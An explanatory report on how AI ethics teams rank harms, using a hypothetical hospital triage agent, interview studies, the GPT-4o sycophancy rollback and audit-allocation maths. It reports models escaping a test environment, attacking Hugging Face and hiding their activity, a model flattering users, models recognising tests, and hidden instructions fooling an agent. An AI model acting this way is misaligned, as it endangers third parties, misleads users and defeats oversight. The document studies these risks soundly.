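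AI cyberattacks quickly went from a speculative harm to a documented one. In a paper finalised in February 2025, Bales described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary but expected that better models might allow larger attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. ABC News reported that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous attacks by their own models.

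In each case, the developers had removed safeguards to see what the models could do. The incidents therefore show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would happen with the safeguards on. They matter to the hospital because its description of failure D begins with a human attacker, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without one. Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time.

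The cyberattack forecast did well, but citing it alone doesn't show that the other forecasts will come true. Many people expected AI-generated disinformation to swing elections, but Bales judged in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on results so far.

### The public argument since 2023

The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers studying existing harms objected that the letter gave too much weight to speculative ones. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal Nature replied in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are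 not constructive". Price wrote his defence of taking unlikely disasters seriously partly in answer to that editorial. By the end of the year, the president of the European Commission had repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament, and Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety.

Bristow and colleagues think the press made the two sides look more separate than they were. Both sides want stronger regulation and think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously. The terms used in the dispute are also misleading. People call discrimination a "near-term" problem although it will last for the foreseeable future, and if "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes someone whom the police wrongly target because of a biased algorithm.

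They trace much of the real disagreement to the chance that AI will escape human control, which one side considers serious and the other negligible for the foreseeable future. But the two sides also tend to have different values. People worried about extinction mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while their critics give priority to those who are already worst off. So the two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. At the hospital, the critics might put B before D even if D had the higher expected harm, because B falls on patients who were already getting worse service.

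The warnings of September 2026 restarted the argument and raised its stakes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of "serious" risks, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI recalled having compared AI to nuclear weapons. An AI safety researcher had just publicly resigned, and the cyberattacks had recently been in the news.

The executives called for AI development to slow down, which doesn't fit well with the older suspicion that companies talk about doom to attract investment. They still have a conflict of interest, because a slowdown could also benefit companies that are already ahead.

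The analysts who spoke to ABC News all accepted that AI could do substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about whether it could escape control and kill millions. Jackson said "people's intuition that we're doing something dangerous is right". Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gave the danger some credence but was unsure whether AI could keep improving itself in a rapid loop. Others found the scenario vague and far-fetched. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on AI and cybersecurity, said media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood.

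But coverage of an unlikely danger can be worthwhile if it helps people prevent it. By that standard, the reports about Hugging Face were probably more useful than another estimate of the odds of extinction, because any company that tests AI agents can check whether its own test environment has a route to the internet.

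## What ethics practitioners put first in practice

A company will check its test environment for a route to the internet only if it gives somebody time to do it. What ethics practitioners work on first depends on which harm they judge worst, which they can measure, and which their employer will pay to fix, and these may be three different harms. The hospital team rates failure D, the theft of the whole database, as the most severe. Failure A, the missed emergency, is probably the easiest to measure, and the team has already planned a test for it. Management would probably pay most readily to fix failure C, in which one patient sees another's record, because the hospital's lawyers already know what such a mistake costs.

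Most of the evidence on how practitioners choose which failures to put first comes from interviews. The samples are small, usually 16 to 35 people, and researchers recruited many participants through contacts and referrals. A count such as 16 out of 26 therefore describes the participants, not the industry.

### Judging which harm is worst

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked their 30 practitioners how they defined a social or ethical risk. The most common answer was harm to users or society, but some looked for breaches of their company's published AI principles, and a smaller number for violations of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. An engineer might therefore leave B, the worse answers to patients who write in a second language, off the hospital's list because nothing has broken. Many participants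 saw some value in a loose definition, since a strict one might exclude harms from new technology.

Practitioners usually began by reading about similar systems and imagining the best and worst outcomes, either by brainstorming freely or by working through questions their company had written. This informal worst-case thinking helped them list concerns more than rank them. Ranking was difficult partly because likelihood was hard to judge. One researcher said that a concern could be serious and still leave you unsure whether it was 10% or 90% likely. Practitioners also had no clear guidelines on which fixes could wait. Some fixes would take months or even years, and in practice the choice depended mainly on resources and the product team's priorities.

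The interviewers then introduced FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples, and asked for first impressions. Participants liked the structure of both, and a few said FMEA resembled exercises they already did. But they thought FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system, and they worried that STPA's diagrams would oversimplify social relationships. They also wanted to know how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. STPA was less familiar, and participants wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change how they reward engineers.

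These were quick reactions from people without training in safety engineering. They are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods would find more failures.

When participants filled in the effect of a failure in FMEA, they weren't sure how much to protect the company's interests and how much to protect those of users or society. The same question applies to any ranking. The hospital could describe the effect of failure C as "a patient loses her privacy" or "the hospital pays a fine", and might score the severity of each differently.

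Practitioners in the same organisation can also disagree about which kinds of harm matter most. In *Beyond Templates* (2025), a plan for doctoral research, De Miguel Velazquez recalls teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation. Some practitioners there were most concerned about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others pointed to overreliance and bias. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the public dispute over whether to prioritise catastrophe or present harms also takes place inside companies.

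### Measuring what the data allow

Even a team that agrees on the worst harm may lack the data to test for it. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that academic research often didn't address product teams' problems. Researchers focused on correcting algorithms, while the teams wanted help collecting better data.

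To find failure B, the hospital would need a *disaggregated evaluation*, which measures a system's performance separately for each group of people. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how teams plan these evaluations. The researchers recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who worked on products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager from each team, then ran two 90-minute workshops with each of the seven teams that completed the study.

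The teams had trouble choosing a measure of performance, deciding which groups to compare, and finding data on those groups. Companies that wanted to release a product worldwide often didn't know who was marginalised in each place. Business priorities also led teams to favour customers over marginalised groups. The customer may not be the person affected. For example, when a hospital buys an AI agent, its patients have to rely on the agent's answers.

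Madaio and colleagues encouraged the teams to keep planning on their own between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart. No team had discussed the first workshop's topics by the second, although some had other fairness work under way. The teams may simply have been busy, but they seem to have done this planning only when an outsider scheduled it.

The law can also make measurement harder. Some rules restrict companies from collecting or using data on characteristics such as race and gender, which they may need to find out whether a system treats people unfairly. Practitioners work around this by using substitutes such as language, region or postcode. The hospital may find this easier if its patient records include each person's first language.

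What happens when fairness is nobody's main job is clearer from Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They interviewed 26 people, mostly developers and AI researchers, about projects in 23 countries:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How did they check whether a system was fair? | 3 used explicit measures of fairness, 11 relied on general measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no checking |
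| How did they weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines? | 4 treated it as a core value, 6 as negotiable, and 16 left it out of the decision |
| How did they weigh it against missing features? | 5 gave it equal or higher priority, 2 said it depended on the feature, 16 put features first, and 3 overlooked fairness entirely |

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness measure because it can be high while one group gets much worse results. But measuring fairness properly didn't guarantee that practitioners would make time for it. One participant called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Another, a data science manager, had measured it in at least six ways and still put deadlines first, explaining that fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement.

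The preference for measurable harms also affects which part of a system people test, because it is easier to give a model a thousand standard questions than to watch how people use it for a year. De Miguel Velazquez reports from earlier work that 69% of real-world AI harms occurred when people interacted with AI, while most safety evaluations look for failures in the model itself. Records of incidents miss many harms, so the 69% is only a rough guide. No test of the model alone would detect Failure E, in which nurses stop reading messages.

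### What a company will pay to fix

Finding a harm is often easier than getting anyone to fix it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks and webinars. The interviewees described three main obstacles.

Product teams often asked for an ethics review at the end of development, sometimes after they had trained the model. By then, a serious change would delay the launch, and the people who could approve a delay were under pressure to avoid one.

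Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and following an ethics recommendation might lower those figures. One intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by allowing harm than by slowing the platform down, but never saw evidence that strong.

Ethics staff have little formal authority, so they rely on personal relationships, and each reorganisation breaks some of these. One intern had three bosses in three months.

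Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult its fairness staff, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up.

Raising a harm can also be risky for the person who raises it. One interviewee left a company after realising that he might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem appeared close to a launch. Many said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. A practitioner in that position might reasonably put forward a smaller harm that nobody will resent fixing. Many of the more than 150 people invited for an interview refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the published accounts may leave out some of the worst cases.

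Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor needed only one such recommendation to be counted, so the figure isn't the share of recommendations that companies ignored.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. When they were trying to build support, ethics teams tended to choose widely used products, small problems that were easy to fix, or whatever had become a crisis, and severity was at most part of the reason. Some more established teams had written frameworks for comparing the worst possible harms of different systems, which helped them depend less on crises and personal contacts.

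Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but was still told to do their best in the three months before a major launch and that their findings would not matter.

The participants had learned to present a harm as one of three things a company already cares about:

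- **A legal problem.** This worked best. One participant said that if a single lawyer declares something a regulatory requirement, it overrides any amount of disagreement from executives.
- **A fault in the product.** Product teams may not want to discuss justice, but they do want a system that works for its users. One of the people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and offered to help them make a better product.
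- **A crisis.** During elections or after bad press, ethics staff could make changes that product teams would normally resist. The changes sometimes lasted. An engineer who developed a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content in high-risk periods saw it grow into a broader project.

Hasty fixes are also more likely in a crisis. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a list of blocked words that broke some of its other systems.

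Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, found similar motives outside the technology industry. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023, including some in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to show to colleagues.

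The same fears can stop a company from looking for problems. One participant's employer worked on responsible AI but wouldn't talk about it publicly or make visible changes, because it feared journalists would criticise the attempt. Another participant said that even a weak lawsuit could be embarrassing if it reached discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Companies also worried that responsible AI work might create legal risk. If the hospital compared its error rates by language, it would have a document showing that it knew about B. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the comparison, even though no other measurement could reveal the harm.

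### Generative AI and shrinking teams

Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews took place while companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products and, in some cases, cutting staff. Several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work with volunteers. A hiring freeze also left people with more to do, and work without a deadline was easy to drop.

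Generative AI made more people aware of what could go wrong, but it also increased the rewards for launching quickly. One participant told Wang and colleagues that responsible AI had gained attention, but the business had gained more momentum. When large technology companies visibly cut their responsible AI teams, though, a few competitors saw a chance to distinguish themselves by keeping theirs, which was also cheaper than competing on computing power.

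Two participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, who worked on generative AI at different companies, said that staff had known about certain problems before release but hadn't prioritized fixing them. Those problems then dominated the news. Two people is a small sample, and the published account doesn't name the products or say how serious the problems were. Still, their accounts mean that staff had foreseen at least some public failures, and that more brainstorming wouldn't have prevented them.

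Some of the companies' reasons were defensible. Some ethics professionals agreed with releasing an experimental product and learning from how people used it, since nobody could predict every problem. That approach makes sense for garbled appointment times, which a hospital can correct the next day, but it is much harder to justify when the harm is irreversible, as with a stolen database.

In another dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered the feature too exciting to cut. It kept the feature, apparently without the requested restrictions, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

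The more routine procedures that Deng and colleagues describe can help, especially if they force product teams to think about harms early. But the scientist whose findings were not going to matter worked at a company that already had such procedures.

Lack of access may become a bigger problem for auditors of agents. In 2023, one participant had to write programs to collect a product's public output in order to audit it properly, because the product team wouldn't provide a test connection that matched what users saw. That method is slow but possible for a chatbot. With the hospital agent, an outsider who can't reach the export tool has little chance of finding failure D.

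### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one choice it made between a tester's judgement and its own measurements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

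In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, the company explains what it had checked:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
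| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on AI, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

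The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

The trial's good result was particularly weak evidence that this update was safe. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company then judged the updated model by ratings and preferences again. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

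The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B trials overrule the experts. That is a fair criticism, though none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A company that cancelled every update because someone felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the model, when it could also have delayed for a few days and asked the testers to find out what felt wrong. A test of whether the model agreed with bad plans would not have taken long to write.

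The case fits the three kinds of priority quite closely. OpenAI had special tests for the harms it judged most severe, such as help with biological weapons, and it had good data on whether users were pleased. Neither covered the harm from too much agreement, which was too ordinary to count as a catastrophe and often enjoyed by the people exposed to it. Afterwards, OpenAI acknowledged that too much agreement could affect mental health and lead to emotional over-reliance or risky behaviour. It had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

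OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, block a launch even when user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try certain updates early. These promises address the right problem and would be most useful in a case like the first one, where the numbers look good and an expert can't yet explain what is wrong.

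### Whom the business case leaves out

One way to read this evidence is that legal and commercial arguments get problems fixed. Regulation led some companies to set up whole teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer. A participant from a small hiring company told Wang and colleagues that the company would have no customers unless it earned the trust of underserved communities. Once the problem with its update was public, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An ethics team that refuses to talk about lawsuits or sales may keep its principles but change nothing. Some practitioners also sincerely believe that an ethical product is a better one.

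The other reading is that these arguments hide harms to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue. Some of the professionals Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control lost resources as their teams turned to compliance. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the company and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because it made up too little of the platform to affect the company's main targets. Wang and colleagues heard that privacy and bias testing got plenty of support, while work on AI's effects on workers got much less.

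A business argument can also rule out the best remedy. Several people told Ali and colleagues about an ethical problem whose solution was to leave AI out of a feature altogether, which is hard to sell as an improvement to an AI product. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues described the role as a steering wheel rather than a gate, and regretted that this ruled out radical change.

Applied to the hospital's failures, the three arguments would probably work as follows:

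| Failure | Legal problem? | Fault in the product? | Crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed emergency | Yes, if the family learns that an agent sorted the message | Yes | If the press reports a death |
| B: worse answers in a second language | Perhaps, once someone has the figures | Barely visible in the average | Unlikely |
| C: one patient's record shown to another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: theft of the database | Yes | Only if someone tests for attacks | After the theft |
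| E: nurses stop reading messages | Not until it harms a patient | No, the agent works as before | No |

C qualifies on every count, while E has almost nothing to recommend it to a manager, although it makes A far more dangerous.

B shows how a sensible product target can lead a team to make the wrong choice. Second-language patients send only a tenth of the messages, so preventing all four of their extra bad answers a day would lower the overall error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Lowering the error rate for everyone else by 0.25 points would prevent 4.5 bad answers a day. A manager judged on overall accuracy would choose the second improvement, even if everyone involved cared about fairness, and the gap between the two groups would grow.

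The interviews can't show how much harm companies leave unfixed in this way, because ethics staff are likely to think their rejected projects were important and none of the studies followed up the people affected. The GPT-4o case, however, suggests the problem is wider than the second reading implies. ChatGPT's users were OpenAI's customers, and the company was listening to them, but what they liked in the short term was a poor guide to what was good for them.

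Both readings seem right, but about different stages of the work. Legal and commercial arguments are useful for getting money to fix a harm that a team has already ranked near the top of its list, but they are a bad basis for the ranking itself. The hospital team might well get B fixed by warning management about a discrimination claim. But it should rank B by the 15 or so patients a year who come to serious harm, so that B keeps its place if a lawyer decides that nobody is likely to sue.

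## Dividing limited audit effort

Even if failure B belongs at the top of the hospital team's list of harms, the team may do better to spend tomorrow auditing something else. An audit helps patients only if it leads somebody to change something, and a few hours on a smaller harm may lead to more change than the same hours on the largest.

### What another day of auditing changes

Suppose a national health regulator has 100 auditor days left this year to divide between two AI products. The first can alter prescriptions in every hospital in the country, and the regulator estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a faulty update kills 100,000 people. The second sorts ambulance calls, and its mistakes kill two people a year. The regulator thinks that spending all 100 days on the prescribing system would cut the chance of a fatal update by 1%, because auditors could check only a small part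 of how updates reach hospitals. Spending them on the ambulance system would prevent 20% of the deaths it causes.

The prescribing system ranks first by expected harm, at ten deaths a year against two for the ambulance system. But an audit would reduce expected deaths from the prescribing system by only 1%, or 0.1 a year, compared with 20%, or 0.4 a year, for the ambulance system. The auditors would therefore prevent four times as many expected deaths by working on the ambulance system.

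If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the prescribing system's expected harm is 100 deaths a year, the audit averts 1.0 of them, and the prescribing system comes first. The two choices are equally good at a chance of 1 in 2,500, so a regulator that can only place the chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 can't tell from this calculation where to send its auditors. The 1% is no more certain, since nobody has records of how much an audit reduces the chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure is 5%, the prescribing system comes first even at the original odds. The estimate of the audit's effect may be easier to improve than the chance of disaster, because the auditors can ask how much of the update process they would get to see.

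Economists call the effect of one more unit of effort its *marginal* value, and it often falls once the easy problems have been found. At the break-even odds of 1 in 2,500, 100 days on either product avert 0.40 deaths. Suppose the first 40 days on the ambulance system avert 0.36 deaths and the next 60 only 0.04, while work on the prescribing system averts deaths at a steady rate. Spending 40 days on ambulances and 60 on prescriptions would then avert 0.60 deaths. If the regulator had to finish one product before starting the other, it would avert only 0.40, a third less.

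The marginal value of audit time can also rise at first. Auditors may need ten days to understand a complicated system, so a regulator that gave ten products ten days each might learn how they all work without finding any faults.

The hospital team has ten working days. It doesn't know whether the nurses have stopped reading routine messages, so it calls that an even chance, and it estimates what each piece of work would achieve:

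| Work | Days | Cases of serious harm averted a year | Cases averted per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: check the access logs and, if necessary, get the nurses reading again | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| B: compare errors by language and close the gap | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| A: test vaguely worded emergencies and halve the misfiling | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D: rebuild the export tool | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

E comes first because the logs take only an afternoon to check, even though B does far more harm. The figures also depend on one another. Once the nurses are reading again, they catch nearly all the emergencies that the agent misfiles, and the value of working on A falls from 0.3 cases a day to about 0.01. Disconnecting the export tool, which takes half a day and needs no audit, would then do more good per day than testing for A.

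The table's values hold only if somebody acts on what the team finds, and ethics staff can seldom count on that. If there is only a 1 in 5 chance that the agent's supplier will fix B, the value of working on it drops to 0.6 cases a day. Failure C is missing from the table because the team has no way to convert one patient's embarrassment into cases of serious harm. This is a weakness of ranking by cases averted, so a team that uses the method should probably set aside some time for failures it can't convert.

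### What a clean result rules out

A run of clean tests, like the hospital's six months without a theft, doesn't rule out failures. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of messages, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^3000. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests.

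The hospital agent reads 2,000 messages a day, so 3,000 clean tests are consistent with as many as two failures a day. If ten hospitals shared the agent and it read 20,000 messages a day, the same tests would be consistent with as many as 20. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't establish that. To show with the same confidence that the shared agent fails no more than once a year, the hospitals would need about 22 million clean tests.

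Even the 1 in 1,000 bound depends on the tests being independent and representative of real use. A team could produce 3,000 test messages by rewording each of 30 real ones a hundred times. If the agent treats all the versions of a message alike, the team has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

Representative tests can also include too few of the cases the team needs to check. Only two of the hospital's 2,000 daily messages describe an emergency, so a random sample of 3,000 contains about three. An agent that missed 60% of emergencies would still have a 6% chance of getting all three right. To learn about failure A, the team has to test emergencies separately, as it planned in its FMEA table. Even 200 emergencies may be too few, because an agent that misfiles one in 200 has a 37% chance of passing without a mistake. The team would need about 600 emergencies with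 no mistakes to bring the bound down to one in 200.

No sample can represent an attacker, because an attacker chooses the messages and keeps trying. If each version of a hidden instruction has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the agent, someone who sends 3,000 versions has a 95% chance of fooling it at least once. A failure rate that would be tolerable for garbled appointment times therefore gives no useful protection against failure D.

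A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Truong and colleagues observe that evaluators choose which fairness concerns to measure in an ad hoc way, which can waste resources and give people a false sense of security. The hospital's agent might pass a published bias test in English without the hospital learning how it answers patients who write in other languages.

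A company can miss incidents in records it already holds. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. The company wanted to disclose them quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff came across the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

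Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second search divides effort sensibly, giving every transcript a light check and less than 2% a more thorough one. It could still miss a transcript with no recognisable trace of internet access, or one that Claude misjudged when it reviewed the work of other Claude models. Random sampling would have done much worse. If each incident took up one transcript, a random 141,000 of the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 850 chance of including any of the four. The first search did as well as it did because staff had a good idea of where to look. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner,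 so checking one set of transcripts from each partner might have been better still.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it handles correctly today may go wrong tomorrow. Two queries that both pass a test may have very different chances of failing, perhaps 1 in a billion and 1 in 50, and recording only that they passed loses that difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The estimate can come from having the model answer the same query many times or, for one particular output, from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

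The forecast depends on the worst queries in the sample:

1. Draw a sample of queries that resemble those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each.
3. Take the highest few and see how quickly the probabilities climb towards the top of the list.
4. Extend that pattern to the number of queries the model will receive after release.

The third and fourth steps rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. If *q* is the largest probability among *n* queries, then −log *q* is roughly *C* × *n*^(−*k*), where *C* and *k* are constants the researchers fit to the worst queries in the sample.

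In failure C, the agent shows one patient's record to another. Suppose the agent never opens the wrong record in 1,000 test messages, but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so on the worst of them. In a typical batch of 100 of those messages, the worst had a 1 in 100 million chance. Testing ten times as many messages therefore changed the worst probability to its square root. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 messages will have a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a record, and the worst of 100,000, which the agent reads in 50 days, will have a 1 in 10 chance. Using the rule of three on the same 1,000 passes, the team could have concluded only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 333.

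The researchers tested such forecasts on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and acting to gain power. The forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times more queries than the sample contained. For misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The team also used forecasts to decide how to allocate a fixed computing budget to automated attempts to make a model misbehave, and chose the better option in 79% of cases. Such forecasts can therefore help auditors decide where to work next, at least when the work consists of running more queries.

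An estimate within a factor of ten is impressive for events that nobody has seen, but an error that size can be too large for some decisions. An error of a factor of four would be enough to reverse the regulator's choice between ambulances and prescriptions.

The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the sample, but patients may start using the agent for something new, and attackers adapt to whatever they find. It works only for behaviours that somebody has named in advance. The hospital would need its supplier's help, because a customer often can't see the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. The method can't assess failure E, in which a nurse has stopped reading, because the agent's probabilities don't describe the nurse's behaviour.

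### Rules for choosing what to examine

Most organisations follow a rule about which harms or systems to audit first, rather than calculating the value of a day of an auditor's time. These rules differ considerably.

**Severity first.** Under Principle 24 of the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that can't address all its effects on people at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The hospital would start with the theft of the database and come to B last. This rule prevents anyone from pushing a terrible harm down the list by guessing a conveniently low probability. But it sets an order for a company that will eventually get to everything. An auditor who runs out of time after the first item has in effect chosen to do nothing about the rest, and at the hospital, a week on the theft averts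 0.06 cases of serious harm a year.

Delay deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the supplier plans to let the agent renew prescriptions next month, a day of testing is more useful before the change than after it. Delay also raises the priority of B, because each month of waiting leaves another 1.25 patients seriously harmed, some of them permanently.

**An internal audit of each system.** Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe how a company can audit its own AI products before launch. The auditors work in five stages:

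1. *Scoping:* they review what the system is for, who might be affected and which principles apply.
2. *Mapping:* they find out who is building the system and how, and begin an FMEA to decide which risks to test first.
3. *Artifact collection:* they gather the documents on the data, the model and the design, or have the product team write the missing ones.
4. *Testing:* they test the system against the priorities they have set.
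5. *Reflection:* they weigh the results and decide what should happen next.

The framework describes an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The other wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The worst outcome there at first seems to be a disappointed customer.

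Under almost any ranking by severity, all the auditors would go to the screening tool. But in the early stages, auditors can find problems with the smile detector with very little work. It will fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures where a formal photograph doesn't call for a smile. Its dataset also skews young, with 77.8% of the people in it aged 45 or under, which an auditor could learn in an hour of reading. The harm is small, but the company can still collect more photographs before launch.

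The most valuable result of auditing the screening tool might be a decision not to build it. Raji and colleagues want internal audits to be able to inform such a decision, which outsiders who arrive after launch can hardly do. Internal auditors can also see training data and unfinished models, while outsiders often see only the system's output. But internal auditors are judging their own employer's work, and the process is slow by design. Raji and colleagues call it "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A company with 50 products could not audit each one this thoroughly.

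Raji and colleagues explicitly leave open which systems to audit and describe prioritizing risks as a separate research topic. They allow a lighter version of the process, so a company might take every product through scoping and reserve the later stages for those where scoping finds a concern.

**Criteria for a short list.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document that sets the company's threshold for severe harm, also explains how it picks the few dangers it tracks most closely. A danger has to meet five criteria:

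- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm would reach the company's threshold.
- *Net new:* people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

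Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met OpenAI's criteria for its main list of risks, which include measurability. A framework built on thresholds can reasonably require this, because a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a line that nobody can measure. But measurability can be a poor guide to dividing effort, because another month of research may do the most good on a severe danger that has no good test yet. OpenAI partly deals with this through a second list of areas for research, which includes models that hide their abilities during tests and models that undermine the safeguards around them. Those areas don't trigger the same commitments.

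The last two criteria exclude more than they seem to. Hospitals served second-language patients badly long before AI, so B might not count as net new even if it happened at thousands of hospitals. Gradual dependence on AI is neither sudden nor clearly beyond repair, which rules out E at any scale. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, which could change these criteria.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other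 risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Manipulation resembles the persuasion risk that OpenAI took off its own list three months before the EU published the code. That removal is perhaps the best argument for a list that companies can't edit, since otherwise they may drop a danger from audits simply because it is hard to test. The drawback of a fixed list is that signatories have to examine all four risks even where another day of work would change nothing.

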